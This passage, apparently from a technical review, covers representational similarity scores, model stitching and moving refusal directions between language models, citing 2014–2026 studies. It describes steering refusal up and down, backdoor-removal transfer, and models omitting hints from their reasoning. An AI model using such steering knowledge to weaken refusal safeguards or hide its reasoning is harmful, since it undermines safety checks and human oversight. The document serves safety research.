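(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

When τ is 0.81, a raw CKA of 0.85 is rescaled to 0.21. Researchers who report the best score among many pairs of layers must search for the best pair again in every shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

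Shuffling corrects for inflation from chance, but it would not correct the toy example's score, even with more inputs. When both models react very strongly to the same input, their agreement is real but unrelated to harm.

### From matching activations to changing outputs

Cárdenas Piepereit measured similarity scores in a few models and then intervened on the same models. The study used Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which are ordinary text generators, and FLAN-T5-base, which has a separate encoder that reads the whole input in both directions. The scores came from 12 pairs of related words and 12 pairs of synonyms. In the text generators, the activation at the first token was so large that almost any two words had a cosine near 1, so Cárdenas Piepereit had to leave that token out.

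For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the study also scored untrained copies with random weights. In the middle layers the results were:

| Score | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training appears to have destroyed nearly all the resemblance between the two models when it is measured by CKA or Procrustes, but neighbour overlap gives the expected order. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large dimensions in the trained models, but adopted this explanation after seeing the results.

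The small number of words may explain why untrained networks scored so high. With at most 48 words and activations of several hundred numbers, the formula for random data predicts a CKA above 0.9. If untrained networks map different words to nearly perpendicular directions, a rotation can also align one network's set with the other's almost perfectly, however the words are paired. A baseline with shuffled word pairings would show how much of the 0.81 is due to the small number of words.

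Cárdenas Piepereit next trained a small network to convert one model's middle-layer activation for a question into another model's activation for the same question. In a test on 20 new questions, a conversion counted as correct if it was closer to the right target activation than to the other 19. The trained converter was correct for 45% to 50% of the questions in all three pairs of text generators, compared with 5% by chance and 5% to 15% for an untrained converter. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the trained converter did no better than chance.

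Neighbour overlap would not have predicted that failure. Its value for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 falls largely within the range of 0.19 to 0.43 found among the text generators, whose activations converted. Raw CKA did separate the failing pair from the text generators, where it ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, even though it had ranked trained and untrained networks the wrong way round. With only one failing pair, that separation could easily be a coincidence.

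In the insertion trials mentioned earlier, the target received only the prompt "Answer:", and the converted activation replaced the last token's activation at a middle layer. A trial counted as a success if the target's representation of the resulting text was closer to the source question than to any of the other 19 questions. The control inserted the activation for an unrelated question.

| Source and target | Questions matched | Output matched | Output matched, control |
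|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

So the pair with the best conversion had no detectable effect on the output. Mistral was also the only model in which synonyms clustered reliably at every layer tested, which might have suggested it would be a good target. The failures could come from Mistral's size, the choice of layer, or the compressed 4-bit weights that the study used for Phi-3 and Mistral.

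The positive result is also uncertain. The 23.3% success rate was 7 successes in 30 attempts, with a confidence interval from 10% to 40% and a corrected p-value of 0.047. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the attempts reused ten questions three times each and so were not fully independent. The largest model had 7 billion parameters. The study is therefore good evidence that matching activations does not guarantee an effect on behaviour, but weak evidence about how often such an effect occurs.

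*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) is a larger comparison that covers other kinds of transfer. It tested how well similarity scores predict whether image and text models can be aligned for retrieval, and how well they predict the performance that survives when models are merged. For alignment, neighbour overlap had a predictive score of 0.82, Procrustes 0.45 and CKA 0.34. For merging, neighbour overlap scored 0.42, Procrustes 0.37 and CKA 0.25. Neighbour overlap looks like the best of the three for a first screening, though its advantage is smaller for merging, which is closer to copying weight changes.

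*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether similar embeddings for two African languages predict that a skill learned in one will carry over to the other. CKA significantly predicted transfer in only 2 of 9 conditions. Correlations between similarity and transfer were 0.37 to 0.60 within individual models, but −0.18 when the models were pooled. A score can therefore help choose among options for one model but mislead when used to compare models.

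### Do similar directions have similar effects?

Researchers can also compare individual directions rather than whole layers. For example, they can map the source model's refusal direction into the target model and compute its cosine with the target's own refusal direction. A moderate cosine is weak evidence that the transfer will work. If both directions have length one and their cosine is 0.5, the mapped direction has a component of 0.5 along the target's direction and a component of 0.87 perpendicular to it. Adding the mapped direction therefore moves the target's activations mostly perpendicular to its own refusal direction, and the effect of that movement depends on how later layers respond.

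Two studies tested cosine similarity as a predictor inside single models, where no map between models can introduce errors. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used three models, each of which generates both text and images with the same weights. For concepts such as happy versus sad, they built one steering vector from pairs of sentences and another from pairs of images, then used the sentence vector to steer images and the image vector to steer text. They measured success with a ratio similar to recovery.

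Over 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the Spearman rank correlation between cosine similarity and transfer success was 0.38, and the ordinary correlation was 0.22. The 0.38 is a rough figure because the 63 points pool three models and count each concept several times. The correlation also varied a great deal, reaching 0.76 for text vectors applied to images in the model UniAR. In another model, Emu3.5, the text and image vectors were nearly perpendicular for every concept except colour, yet text vectors steered images slightly better on average than image vectors did. This is partly because Emu3.5's image vectors were weak, which makes the ratio between the two easy to inflate.

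In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and tried to steer them to mention the hint in their written reasoning. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from different sets of questions had cosine similarities between 0.30 and 0.64, far above the 0.02 or so typical of random directions. But steering with them had no reliable effect, even in the settings where the researchers had built them, so the direction they shared did not control the behaviour.

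In Gemma-3 12B, vectors computed from average activations were almost perpendicular to vectors found by optimisation at the same layer, with cosines within 0.04 of zero. Yet their effects were similar. On one set of questions, vectors built by each of the four methods raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. A model can evidently have several separate directions that lead to the same behaviour, so a low cosine does not show that a transplant will fail.

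The setting in which Nguyen and colleagues applied a vector did predict success. Borrowed vectors tended to work where a vector built for that setting worked, and their success in their original setting mattered little. Some of this correlation came from measuring both effects on the same questions, and it weakened when the researchers measured each effect on a separate half of the questions. The correlation still suggests checking before any transplant whether the target responds to its own steering vector.

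### What a score can screen out

If a similarity score is no better than its shuffled baseline, the chosen layers show no detectable common structure on the chosen inputs, and a map fitted to them may only be fitting noise. The cause might be a poor choice of layer or a mistake in pairing the data, and both are easy to fix before an intervention. A large Procrustes residual is more specific evidence that no rotation matches the whole layer well, because the formula gives the best possible rotation. A more general linear map might still work, and because the residual adds up errors in every coordinate, the layers might still match well along the harm direction.

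A high similarity score does not guarantee that a transplant will work, because the score averages over the whole layer and refusal may occupy only a small part of it. A coverage score is more relevant because it measures how much of a particular direction lies where there was data to fit the map. Even a good fit on the relevant activations may not be enough. *Thinking in Different Spaces* found a near-zero correlation between how well a map fitted and how well the transferred correction worked.

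No similarity score based only on activations at the layer where the transfer is made can fully predict whether it will work. Suppose two target models are identical up to layer 15 and differ in every layer after it. Their activations at layer 15 are the same on every input, so any score comparing those activations with the source's will be the same for both. Yet adding the same steering vector at layer 15 could make one model refuse and leave the other's answers unchanged, because their later layers use the activations differently. Detecting this difference requires running those layers on the transferred activations.

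## What does joining two networks together prove?

Model stitching feeds a source model's activations into a target's later layers and measures the result, so it tests the part of the target that similarity scores leave out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train two networks and freeze their weights.
2. Cut each network at a layer, keeping the source's early layers and the target's later ones.
3. Put a small new layer between the two halves and train only that layer.
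4. Compare the joined network's accuracy on new inputs with the target's own accuracy.

Let a(x) be the source's activation at the cut, b(x) the target's activation there, and g the target's later layers. The target normally computes g(b(x)). The stitched network computes g(S(a(x))), where S is the joining layer. Researchers call the accuracy lost relative to the target alone the stitching penalty. If the target classifies 94% of images correctly and the stitched network 92%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

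The joining layer usually multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), who introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, explained that the layer has to be simple because some map from a(x) to b(x) always exists if a(x) contains enough information to reconstruct the input. One could reconstruct the input and run it through the target's early layers. We can therefore learn how the source organises its information only if the map is simple.

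### What the first experiments found

Lenc and Vedaldi stitched image classifiers together and found that many of the hybrids were nearly as accurate as the originals. Early layers worked even when the two networks had learned different tasks. For example, some early layers from a network that recognised places were compatible with AlexNet, an early object classifier.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) asked whether successful networks are all alike inside. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and stitched each pair at every layer. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 points. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, layers trained without labels could replace layers trained with them, with a loss of up to 5 points. Early layers from a source trained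 on 25,000 images even raised the accuracy of a target trained on 10,000.

CKA is symmetric, so it could have shown only a difference, not that improvement. Adding a thousand coordinates of random noise to the source also lowers CKA, whereas a joining layer can ignore them. To check that the joining layer was not learning the task by itself, Bansal and colleagues also stitched from an untrained network. The stitched network performed much worse, especially when the join was at a later layer.

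Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently obtained similar results with three kinds of image network. In ResNet-20, one of the three, stitched networks nearly matched the target's accuracy at most layers and kept 80% of it at the worst layer. Stitches that worked well could have quite different CKA values.

### What the joining layer learns to match

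These results depend on what researchers train the joining layer to do. There are four main objectives, each averaged over the training inputs and minimised:

- **Labels:** CE(g(S(a(x))), y)
- **Outputs:** CE(g(S(a(x))), g(b(x)))
- **Activations, or direct matching:** ‖S(a(x)) − b(x)‖
- **Later processing, or functional latent alignment:** the average over layers l of ‖g_l(S(a(x))) − g_l(b(x))‖ / ‖g_l(b(x))‖

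CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the stitched network gives the desired answer a low probability, and y is the correct label. Researchers often call the first two objectives task loss matching. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) proposed the fourth objective in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. In its formula, g_l(h) is the target's activation at layer l when its activation at the cut is h. The layers run from the cut to the last one before the output.

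Matching labels or outputs can be too weak a test. Suppose the target network computes a harm number that is 3 for dangerous requests and 0 for all others, and refuses when the number exceeds 2. The source network computes a number that is 1 when a prompt contains violent words and 0 otherwise. If violent words appear in all the dangerous training prompts and none of the harmless ones, a joining layer that multiplies the source's number by 3 gets every training prompt right. Multiplying by 300 works just as well, although the target's harm number is never 300 on a real prompt. With either multiplier, the stitched network answers a politely worded request for poison that contains no violent words. Matching activations directly would rule out multiplying by 300, but it would not expose the reliance on violent words, because multiplying by 3 reproduces the target's activations exactly on the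 training prompts.

Direct matching can also be too strict, because it ignores how the later layers use the activation. Suppose that a tenth of the prompts are dangerous and that the source holds the target's harm number plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.9. The source still separates most dangerous prompts from harmless ones. But least squares shrinks predictions toward the average when the input is noisy, and the best fit here is half the source's number plus 0.15. A dangerous prompt with a typical source number of 3 then gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.15 = 1.65, which is below the threshold, so the target answers it. A joining layer trained on labels would learn to scale the number up. Direct matching also penalises errors in coordinates that the later layers don't use.

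In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, direct matching worked fairly well at many cuts but failed badly at several where task loss matching succeeded. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained joining layers by direct matching for thirty passes through the data without reaching high accuracy, whereas four passes of training on labels reached nearly 90%.

### Stitches that succeed for the wrong reason

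Hernandez and colleagues were also the first to show how easily label matching can succeed. They trained 16 small image networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of layers in the source to every block in the target. Accuracy was high whenever the source layer came at the same relative depth as the target layer or later, even when the two were far apart. For example, the output of a layer near the end of one network could replace the first few layers of another. They had expected each source layer to fit only one or two target layers at a similar depth.

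A joined network may classify an image correctly because the joining layer needs to pass on only the image's class, which late layers still hold. Or the joining layer may produce artificial activations that happen to trigger the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues looked for such activations by measuring how far the joining layer's output was from the target network's own activations, but the result was inconclusive.

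Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found clearer evidence for artificial activations. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and gave each similarity measure two simple tests. Within one network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks of the same design, it should be most similar to the layer in the same position. The table shows how often each measure picked the expected layer:

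| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, label matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Ties may explain part of label matching's failure. When many layers can be stitched with almost full accuracy, tiny differences decide which one ranks first. But Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's usual activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors could distinguish label-matched activations from the target's own almost perfectly. This happened even at some cuts where they had stitched a layer to itself and the joining layer initially changed nothing. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its activations looked normal.

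Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to classify the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to classify the colour while the digit varied. They trained and tested the joining layer on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The colour network's early layers could replace the digit network's at every cut, and the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

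The source might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a source on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the joining layer only on colour patches. Accuracy was 100% at every cut, compared with 99% for the target on its own digits. They also replaced the source with ten clusters of random vectors and again matched the target's accuracy.

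Larger networks gave mixed results. The table lists the percentage of correct answers at three of the six cuts:

| Source and target | First cut | Third cut | Last cut | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes, to birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet to stylised images | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised images to ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

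The stylised images have misleading textures, so a network has to rely on shape to classify them. The birdsong network classifies pictures of sound recordings. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that several of these stitches depart from the original method by training the joining layer on a different task from the target's. Their experiment with matched digits and colours does not have this problem.

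Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering, and linear algebra supports this explanation. If the centres of ten clusters point in ten linearly independent directions, a matrix can map them to any ten points. The joining layer can therefore send each cluster to a point where the target network gives the desired answer, whatever the cluster originally stood for. They showed this directly by stitching a digit network to itself with every label moved up by one, so that the correct output for a picture of a 7 was 8. This worked well at the later cuts. When they added noise until the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

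Clustering also explains why Bansal and colleagues' check with an untrained network did not reveal the problem. An untrained network does not sort images into clean clusters, but a trained one does, even if it sorts them by the wrong cue.

A failed stitch is easier to interpret than a successful one, but it isn't conclusive. Balogh and Jelasity argue that if even label matching fails, the two layers differ in function. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because training may have missed a map that would have worked.

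### What the theory guarantees

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved two results that help explain these experiments. The first concerns a cut just before a linear output layer. A linear joining layer followed by a linear output layer is itself a linear readout of the source's activations. The best stitched error therefore equals the error of the best linear readout from the source, so a stitch at this point tests only the source. This makes the perfect score for clustered noise at the last cut less surprising.

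The second result is an upper bound for earlier cuts. Let R be the target's own mean squared error and Ã the mean squared error that remains after the best linear prediction of the target's activations from the source's. Let κ limit how much the target's later layers can amplify a change, so that moving the activation by a distance of 1 moves the output by at most κ. Then

R_stitched ≤ R + κ²Ã + 2κ√(ÃR)

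The right-hand side is a perfect square, so the bound is the same as

√R_stitched ≤ √R + κ√Ã

In words, the stitched network's error is at most the target's own error plus the activation error after the later layers amplify it. If R is 0.04, Ã is 0.01 and κ is 1, the stitched error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. If κ is 10, the limit is 1.44, which may guarantee very little.

The theorem assumes a linear joining layer, squared error and a known limit κ on amplification, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, and κ can be large in a deep network. Ã links the theorem to kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. Ã and CKA both depend on how far the two models' directions of variation overlap, but CKA weights each overlap by the variance in both models, while Ã uses only the variance in the target.

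A high CKA does not guarantee that Ã is small enough to be useful. In the earlier example with one very large coordinate, CKA is almost 1, but Ã is 3.5, which is B's entire variance in harm. Insulla and colleagues also note that close alignment implies a good stitch, but the converse does not hold.

### Training on inputs that the source cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues try to detect when two networks rely on different cues. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the source's activation at the cut is almost the same as for x. The result, x′, may look nothing like x. They then train the joining layer on these artificial images, using the target's own response to x′ as the goal. For output matching, the objective becomes

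CE(g(S(a(x′))), g(b(x′)))

Suppose the source recognises cats by one coloured pixel. The artificial image then needs only that pixel and can be noise everywhere else. A target that relies on shape does not respond to the noise as it would to a cat, so the joining layer learns the wrong response and fails on real photographs. If both networks rely on the same cues, the target responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the joining layer learns a useful map. The method cannot help with label matching, because label matching never uses the target's response to x′.

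The main test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the target. One source was trained on images in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class, and it did little better than chance on images without the pixel. Ordinary stitching still rated this source as highly similar to the target in the deep layers under all four objectives that Athanasiadis and colleagues used, including direct matching and functional latent alignment. With the artificial images, similarity fell quickly to chance for every objective except label matching. It fell much less for networks that differed only in their random initialisation.

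The method also made joining layers less likely to exploit new cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues added the telltale pixels to the images used for stitching, although neither network had been trained on images containing them. Ordinary joining layers learned to use the pixels, but with artificial images this effect shrank a great deal and often almost disappeared.

This is an improvement, but it leaves some doubt about what a low score means. The artificial images can be far from what either network normally processes, so two networks might disagree on them and still use the same cues on real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity to check against. No objective was best for every architecture. In transformers, output matching gave the highest similarity but also exploited new cues more. The study covered only image classifiers.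 Prompts consist of separate tokens, which cannot be adjusted as smoothly as pixels, so the method would need changes before anyone could apply it to refusal.

### Exchanging part of a state

A joining layer replaces the target's whole activation, so it can produce one standard state for each answer and ignore everything else the target normally represents. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only the part that drives the behaviour. The method learns a rotation for each model, with an overall scale, that gathers the relevant information into a few coordinates. It then copies those coordinates from source to target:

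h_new = Q_t⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_t h_t + D Q_s h_s]

Here h_t and h_s are the activations of the target and source, Q_t and Q_s are the learned rotations, and D keeps the relevant coordinates and sets the others to zero. Suppose the first coordinate after rotation represents harm and the second represents topic. If the target is at (0, 5) and the source is at (3, −2), the exchange gives (3, 5). The target takes on the source's level of harm but keeps its own topic.

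Grant trains the rotations so that the target then behaves as the new value requires. This test is stricter than stitching in three ways. The copied part has to work alongside the rest of the target's current activation. The exchange has to succeed in both directions, and Grant reports the worse result. It also has to succeed between two states of the same model, which discourages the rotations from mixing irrelevant activity into the shared coordinates. An ordinary stitching layer can draw on parts of the source's activation that have no effect on the source's own behaviour.

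Grant compared the methods on small recurrent networks that read up to 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number. Stitching was almost perfect even when the joining layer could pass on only two dimensions. Exchanging states needed about four, which suggests that the two-dimensional stitch left out part of what the networks normally use. In another comparison, a recurrent network and a transformer were fairly similar by CKA, but exchanges between them mostly failed. The recurrent network stores a running count, whereas the transformer counts the symbols again at each step, so changing the transformer's stored state has little effect on its answer.

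In one experiment, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model to be toxic or nontoxic and exchanged their states. Exchanges worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one, but the nontoxic models showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence about separately trained chat models, because Grant used only three training runs of each kind and all the models started as copies of the same model. Grant also concedes that the method cannot guarantee the exchanged coordinates are free of irrelevant activity.

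### What a successful stitch means for refusal

When a stitched or mapped model scores well, usable information has crossed from source to target, but the target may not use it for the same reason as the source. Applying this to refusal is an inference, because nearly all the experiments on misleading stitches used image classifiers. But refusal may be easier to imitate than digit classification. It has two main outcomes, so a map that carries one number can be enough, whatever that number represents in the source.

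Researchers who transfer features between language models often fit their maps on activations alone, without labels, but this does not show what the features track. Testing on new kinds of input, the last condition of the working standard, can separate cues that occur together in the training prompts. For maps trained on behaviour, the experiment with shifted labels suggests a further control, which is fitting the same kind of map to make the target model refuse an arbitrary group of prompts, such as questions about gardening. If that works just as well, the map is flexible enough to produce refusals for any group of prompts that the source model's activations distinguish, so its success on harmful prompts is little evidence that the two models share a concept of harm.

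## How is a safety behaviour carried from one model's activations to another's?

A stitched network needs the source model every time it runs. An activation transplant needs the source only to build a map and a direction, after which researchers can run the target alone with the carried direction added. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to carry two safety tools between language models. One made the target refuse harmful prompts, and the other removed backdoors, which are hidden triggers that set off unwanted behaviour. They trained their maps on data from each task, whereas several later studies fit simpler maps on ordinary text.

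### Pairing the models and fitting the map

Researchers first choose which layers to connect. Two models rarely have the same number of layers, so researchers usually match their relative depth. *VERS* (2026), which carries steering directions between reasoning models, connects them about 70% of the way through, so block 20 of a 28-block source corresponds to block 34 of a 48-block target. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues connect models halfway through, except for Qwen2.5-72B, whose own refusal direction works only at three quarters of its depth.

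Next, researchers run the same texts through both models and record the activations in pairs. Tokenizers split text differently, so the tenth token in one model may not match the tenth in the other. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this by using only the last token of each prompt. Their general-purpose map uses 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. *VERS* takes about 46,700 positions from web documents and reasoning traces. It puts all the traces of a question in either the fitting data or the validation data, because near-duplicates in both would make the map look better than it is.

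Most of these studies then fit the map by ridge regression. As before, X and Y hold the source's and target's activations, with one prompt per column and the means subtracted. Ridge regression finds the matrix M that minimises

‖Y − MX‖² + λ‖M‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large entries in M, and λ sets how heavily. The solution has a closed form:

M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

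A constant vector b then restores the means, so the predicted target activation is M·h_A + b. Without the penalty, the map would fit noise. If the source has 4,096 numbers per activation, each target coordinate needs 4,096 coefficients, and 5,400 prompts are barely enough to determine them. Armstrong and colleagues choose the penalty strength λ by leaving out each prompt in turn and checking how well a map fitted to the rest predicts its target activation.

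The ridge penalty shrinks a direction more when the source's activations vary less along it. If the squared values of a principal component of those activations add up to s over the fitting prompts, ridge regression keeps s/(s + λ) of the unpenalised fit along that component. With λ = 10, it keeps 99% when s is 990 but only half when s is 10. If the fitting prompts hardly vary in harm, the map will therefore shrink the harm direction more than the others.

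### Why directions and probes need different maps

Steering changes the source's activation from h_A to h_A + a·r. The map sends the new activation to

M(h_A + a·r) + b = (M·h_A + b) + a·Mr

The bracketed term is the target's predicted activation without steering, so steering moves that activation by a·Mr. The constant b cancels, so the carried direction is Mr.

A probe w computes a score from the source's activation, but in the target only h_B is available. Researchers therefore fit a second map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c, and substitute it into the score:

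w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The carried probe is Nᵀw, and the constant w·c only shifts its threshold. If N is the inverse of M, this is the inverse-transpose rule from the earlier stretching example. A map between models of different widths has no inverse, so N must be fitted separately.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, obtained both rules by moving a whole sparse autoencoder between models. The autoencoder detects each feature with one vector and writes it back with another. To use the source's autoencoder in the target, they convert the target's activation with N, run the autoencoder and convert the result back with M. Multiplying N and M into the autoencoder's own matrices turns every detecting vector w into Nᵀw and every writing vector r into Mr. They trained M and N together instead of using ridge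 regression, and added a penalty when converting an activation to the other model and back failed to return the original.

Using the wrong rule can ruin a probe. Suppose the source model's activations are (x, y), the target's are (1000x, 10y), and the source's probe is (1, 1), which computes x + y. The probe rule gives (0.001, 0.1), which still computes x + y in the target. The steering rule gives (1000, 10), which computes 1,000,000x + 100y, so y has almost no effect on the result. The probe fails because the two coordinates are scaled by different amounts. A uniform difference in scale would leave its ranking of prompts unchanged. Real models differ greatly in overall scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per coordinate, within each class of examples, of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

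With the right rule, probes can transfer well between related models. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m and transferred them to Pythia-160m, where they were about as accurate across eight classification tasks as probes trained on Pythia-160m itself.

### Setting the strength

Because ridge regression shrinks directions, the length of Mr is a poor guide to how hard to push. Armstrong and colleagues rescale the carried direction to length one and add it at every position of the chosen layer:

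h_B + α·m·r̂

Here r̂ is the rescaled direction, and m is the median length of the target's activations on ordinary text. α is the smallest of five values at which the target's own direction makes it refuse half of a set of harmless prompts. It ranged from 0.1 for Gemma-2-27B to 0.8 for Llama-3.1-70B. Choosing α this way makes the comparison with the target's own direction fair, but anyone who needs a transplant because they don't have that direction has to tune α another way.

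Comparing responses at a single steering strength can also be misleading. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in a tool-using agent, using the same model and refusal direction. In all five cases that could be scored, the model responded more as an agent than in chat at some strengths and less at others. The same could happen between two models, so testing a range of strengths is safer than testing one.

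### How much of the effect arrives

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, compared copied directions with mapped ones. They computed directions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from pictures of faces, then carried them from Ministral-3-8B to Qwen3-VL-8B. The map was a rotation fitted on either 3,000 general photographs from ImageNet or 3,000 neutral faces. They added each direction to Qwen3-VL's activations as it processed a new face and measured the change in the log-probability it gave to that emotion.

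| Direction added to Qwen3-VL | Mean cosine with its own direction | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3's, copied unchanged | near 0 | no selective effect |
| Ministral-3's, mapped using ImageNet | 0.47 | +3.33 |
| Ministral-3's, mapped using neutral faces | 0.70 | +4.11 |
| Qwen3-VL's own | 1 | +4.96 |

The mapped directions achieved 67% and 83% of the native effect. They also lowered the probabilities of the other five emotions, so the steering was selective. Directions computed from written stories worked too, even though the maps had been fitted only on images. The near-zero cosine between the raw directions therefore reflected the models' different coordinates, and is little evidence of whether the models represent emotions in related ways.

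*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also found that directions carried over by a rotation kept most of the effect of native ones. Averaged across the layers of a Llama model, they scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of how faithfully steering produced the intended concept.

An average can hide complete failures, as Chen and colleagues found when they steered Gemma-2 models to reply in other languages. For each language, they took the difference between mean activations on that language and on English, using 100 paired examples from European Parliament proceedings. They carried the vectors between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and tested them on 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language. To steer, they fixed the activation's component along the vector v at a typical value z for text in that language:

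h + (z − v·h)v

They measured z again in the target, so this procedure needs some text in the desired language.

The carried vectors worked on average, but most languages transferred either almost fully or hardly at all, and more common languages tended to transfer better. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on general internet text, which may have contained too little of the rarer languages to show how the two models' representations of them correspond. That would explain the pattern, but they did not test it by adding more text in those languages.

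The maps were also imperfect. When Chen and colleagues fed the smaller Gemma's mapped activations into the larger one's later layers, the next-token prediction loss was 3.28. The larger model's own loss was 2.36 and the smaller model's was 2.52, so the smaller model's weakness cannot explain the whole gap. Mapping the smaller model's activations to the larger model's space and back raised its loss by less than 1%, which suggests that the mapping preserved the information but the larger model's later layers could not fully use it.

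Carried directions can also appear to beat native ones. Agarwal (2026) tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models and chose the best positive strength for each pair. Pinto reports success rates of 71.0% for carried directions, 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage over native steering was not significant (p = 0.14), and the 20 pairs reuse only five models. Recovery would be 230%, mostly because native directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points.

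Agarwal found that transfer became less reliable in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues did not see this limit for refusal. When they included harmful and harmless prompts in the fitting data, their two smallest targets, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the native effect. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama also steered the 70-billion-parameter version as well as the larger model's own direction did.

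### Describing a direction by shared prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a separate map for every pair of models. They run 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, through each model, subtract the mean activation and scale each result to length one. These activations form the rows of a matrix Â. Multiplying it by a direction r of length one gives a list of 300 cosines:

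u = Âr

The list describes the direction by its similarity to each anchor, and it has 300 entries whatever the model's width. Kim and Han average the lists from several source models into one list, c, and convert it into a direction for the target:

r_B = Â_Bᵀc

This is a weighted sum of the target's anchor activations, with the 300 entries of c as the weights. The target needs no labelled examples of the behaviour.

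Kim and Han tested ten behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and mathematical reasoning, in five model families. Averaged over the behaviours, the lists from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had a cosine similarity of 0.79. For refusal, it ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. They chose each model's layer to maximise this kind of similarity, which inflates the figures somewhat, though similarity was fairly stable across the middle layers.

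In the steering experiment, a refusal direction was built from the other four model families and added to Mistral's activations. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled safe.

| Test prompts | Unsteered | Carried direction | Mistral's own | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81 | 86 | 89 | 82 |
| JailbreakBench | 33 | 65 | 54 | 47 |
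| XSTest | 86 | 100 | 94 | 88 |

Kim and Han call this percentage the refusal rate and report that steering raised it by up to 0.46. That figure is the difference on XSTest between steering toward refusal and steering away from it. Compared with no steering, steering toward refusal raised the rate by 0.14 on XSTest and by 0.32 on JailbreakBench, the largest increase. A random direction raised the JailbreakBench rate by 0.14, so part of that gain may come from disturbing the model.

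The classifier can also label a garbled or irrelevant answer as safe, so a safe response is not necessarily a refusal. This is a concern at the strength used, because in a separate test a random direction of the same strength cut Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 64% to 14%. The carried direction beat the random one on all three sets of prompts, but counting explicit refusals would give a clearer result.

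### Why Gemma did not fit

Gemma-2-9B was the exception in Kim and Han's study, with an average similarity of only 0.19 to the other four models. Its similarity was between 0.23 and 0.30 for refusal, about 0.62 for maths, and slightly negative for factual questions. They also trained a classifier on the other families to identify which of the ten behaviours a prompt belonged to. It was right for 16% of Gemma's prompts, where guessing would give 10%, compared with at least 80% for every other family.

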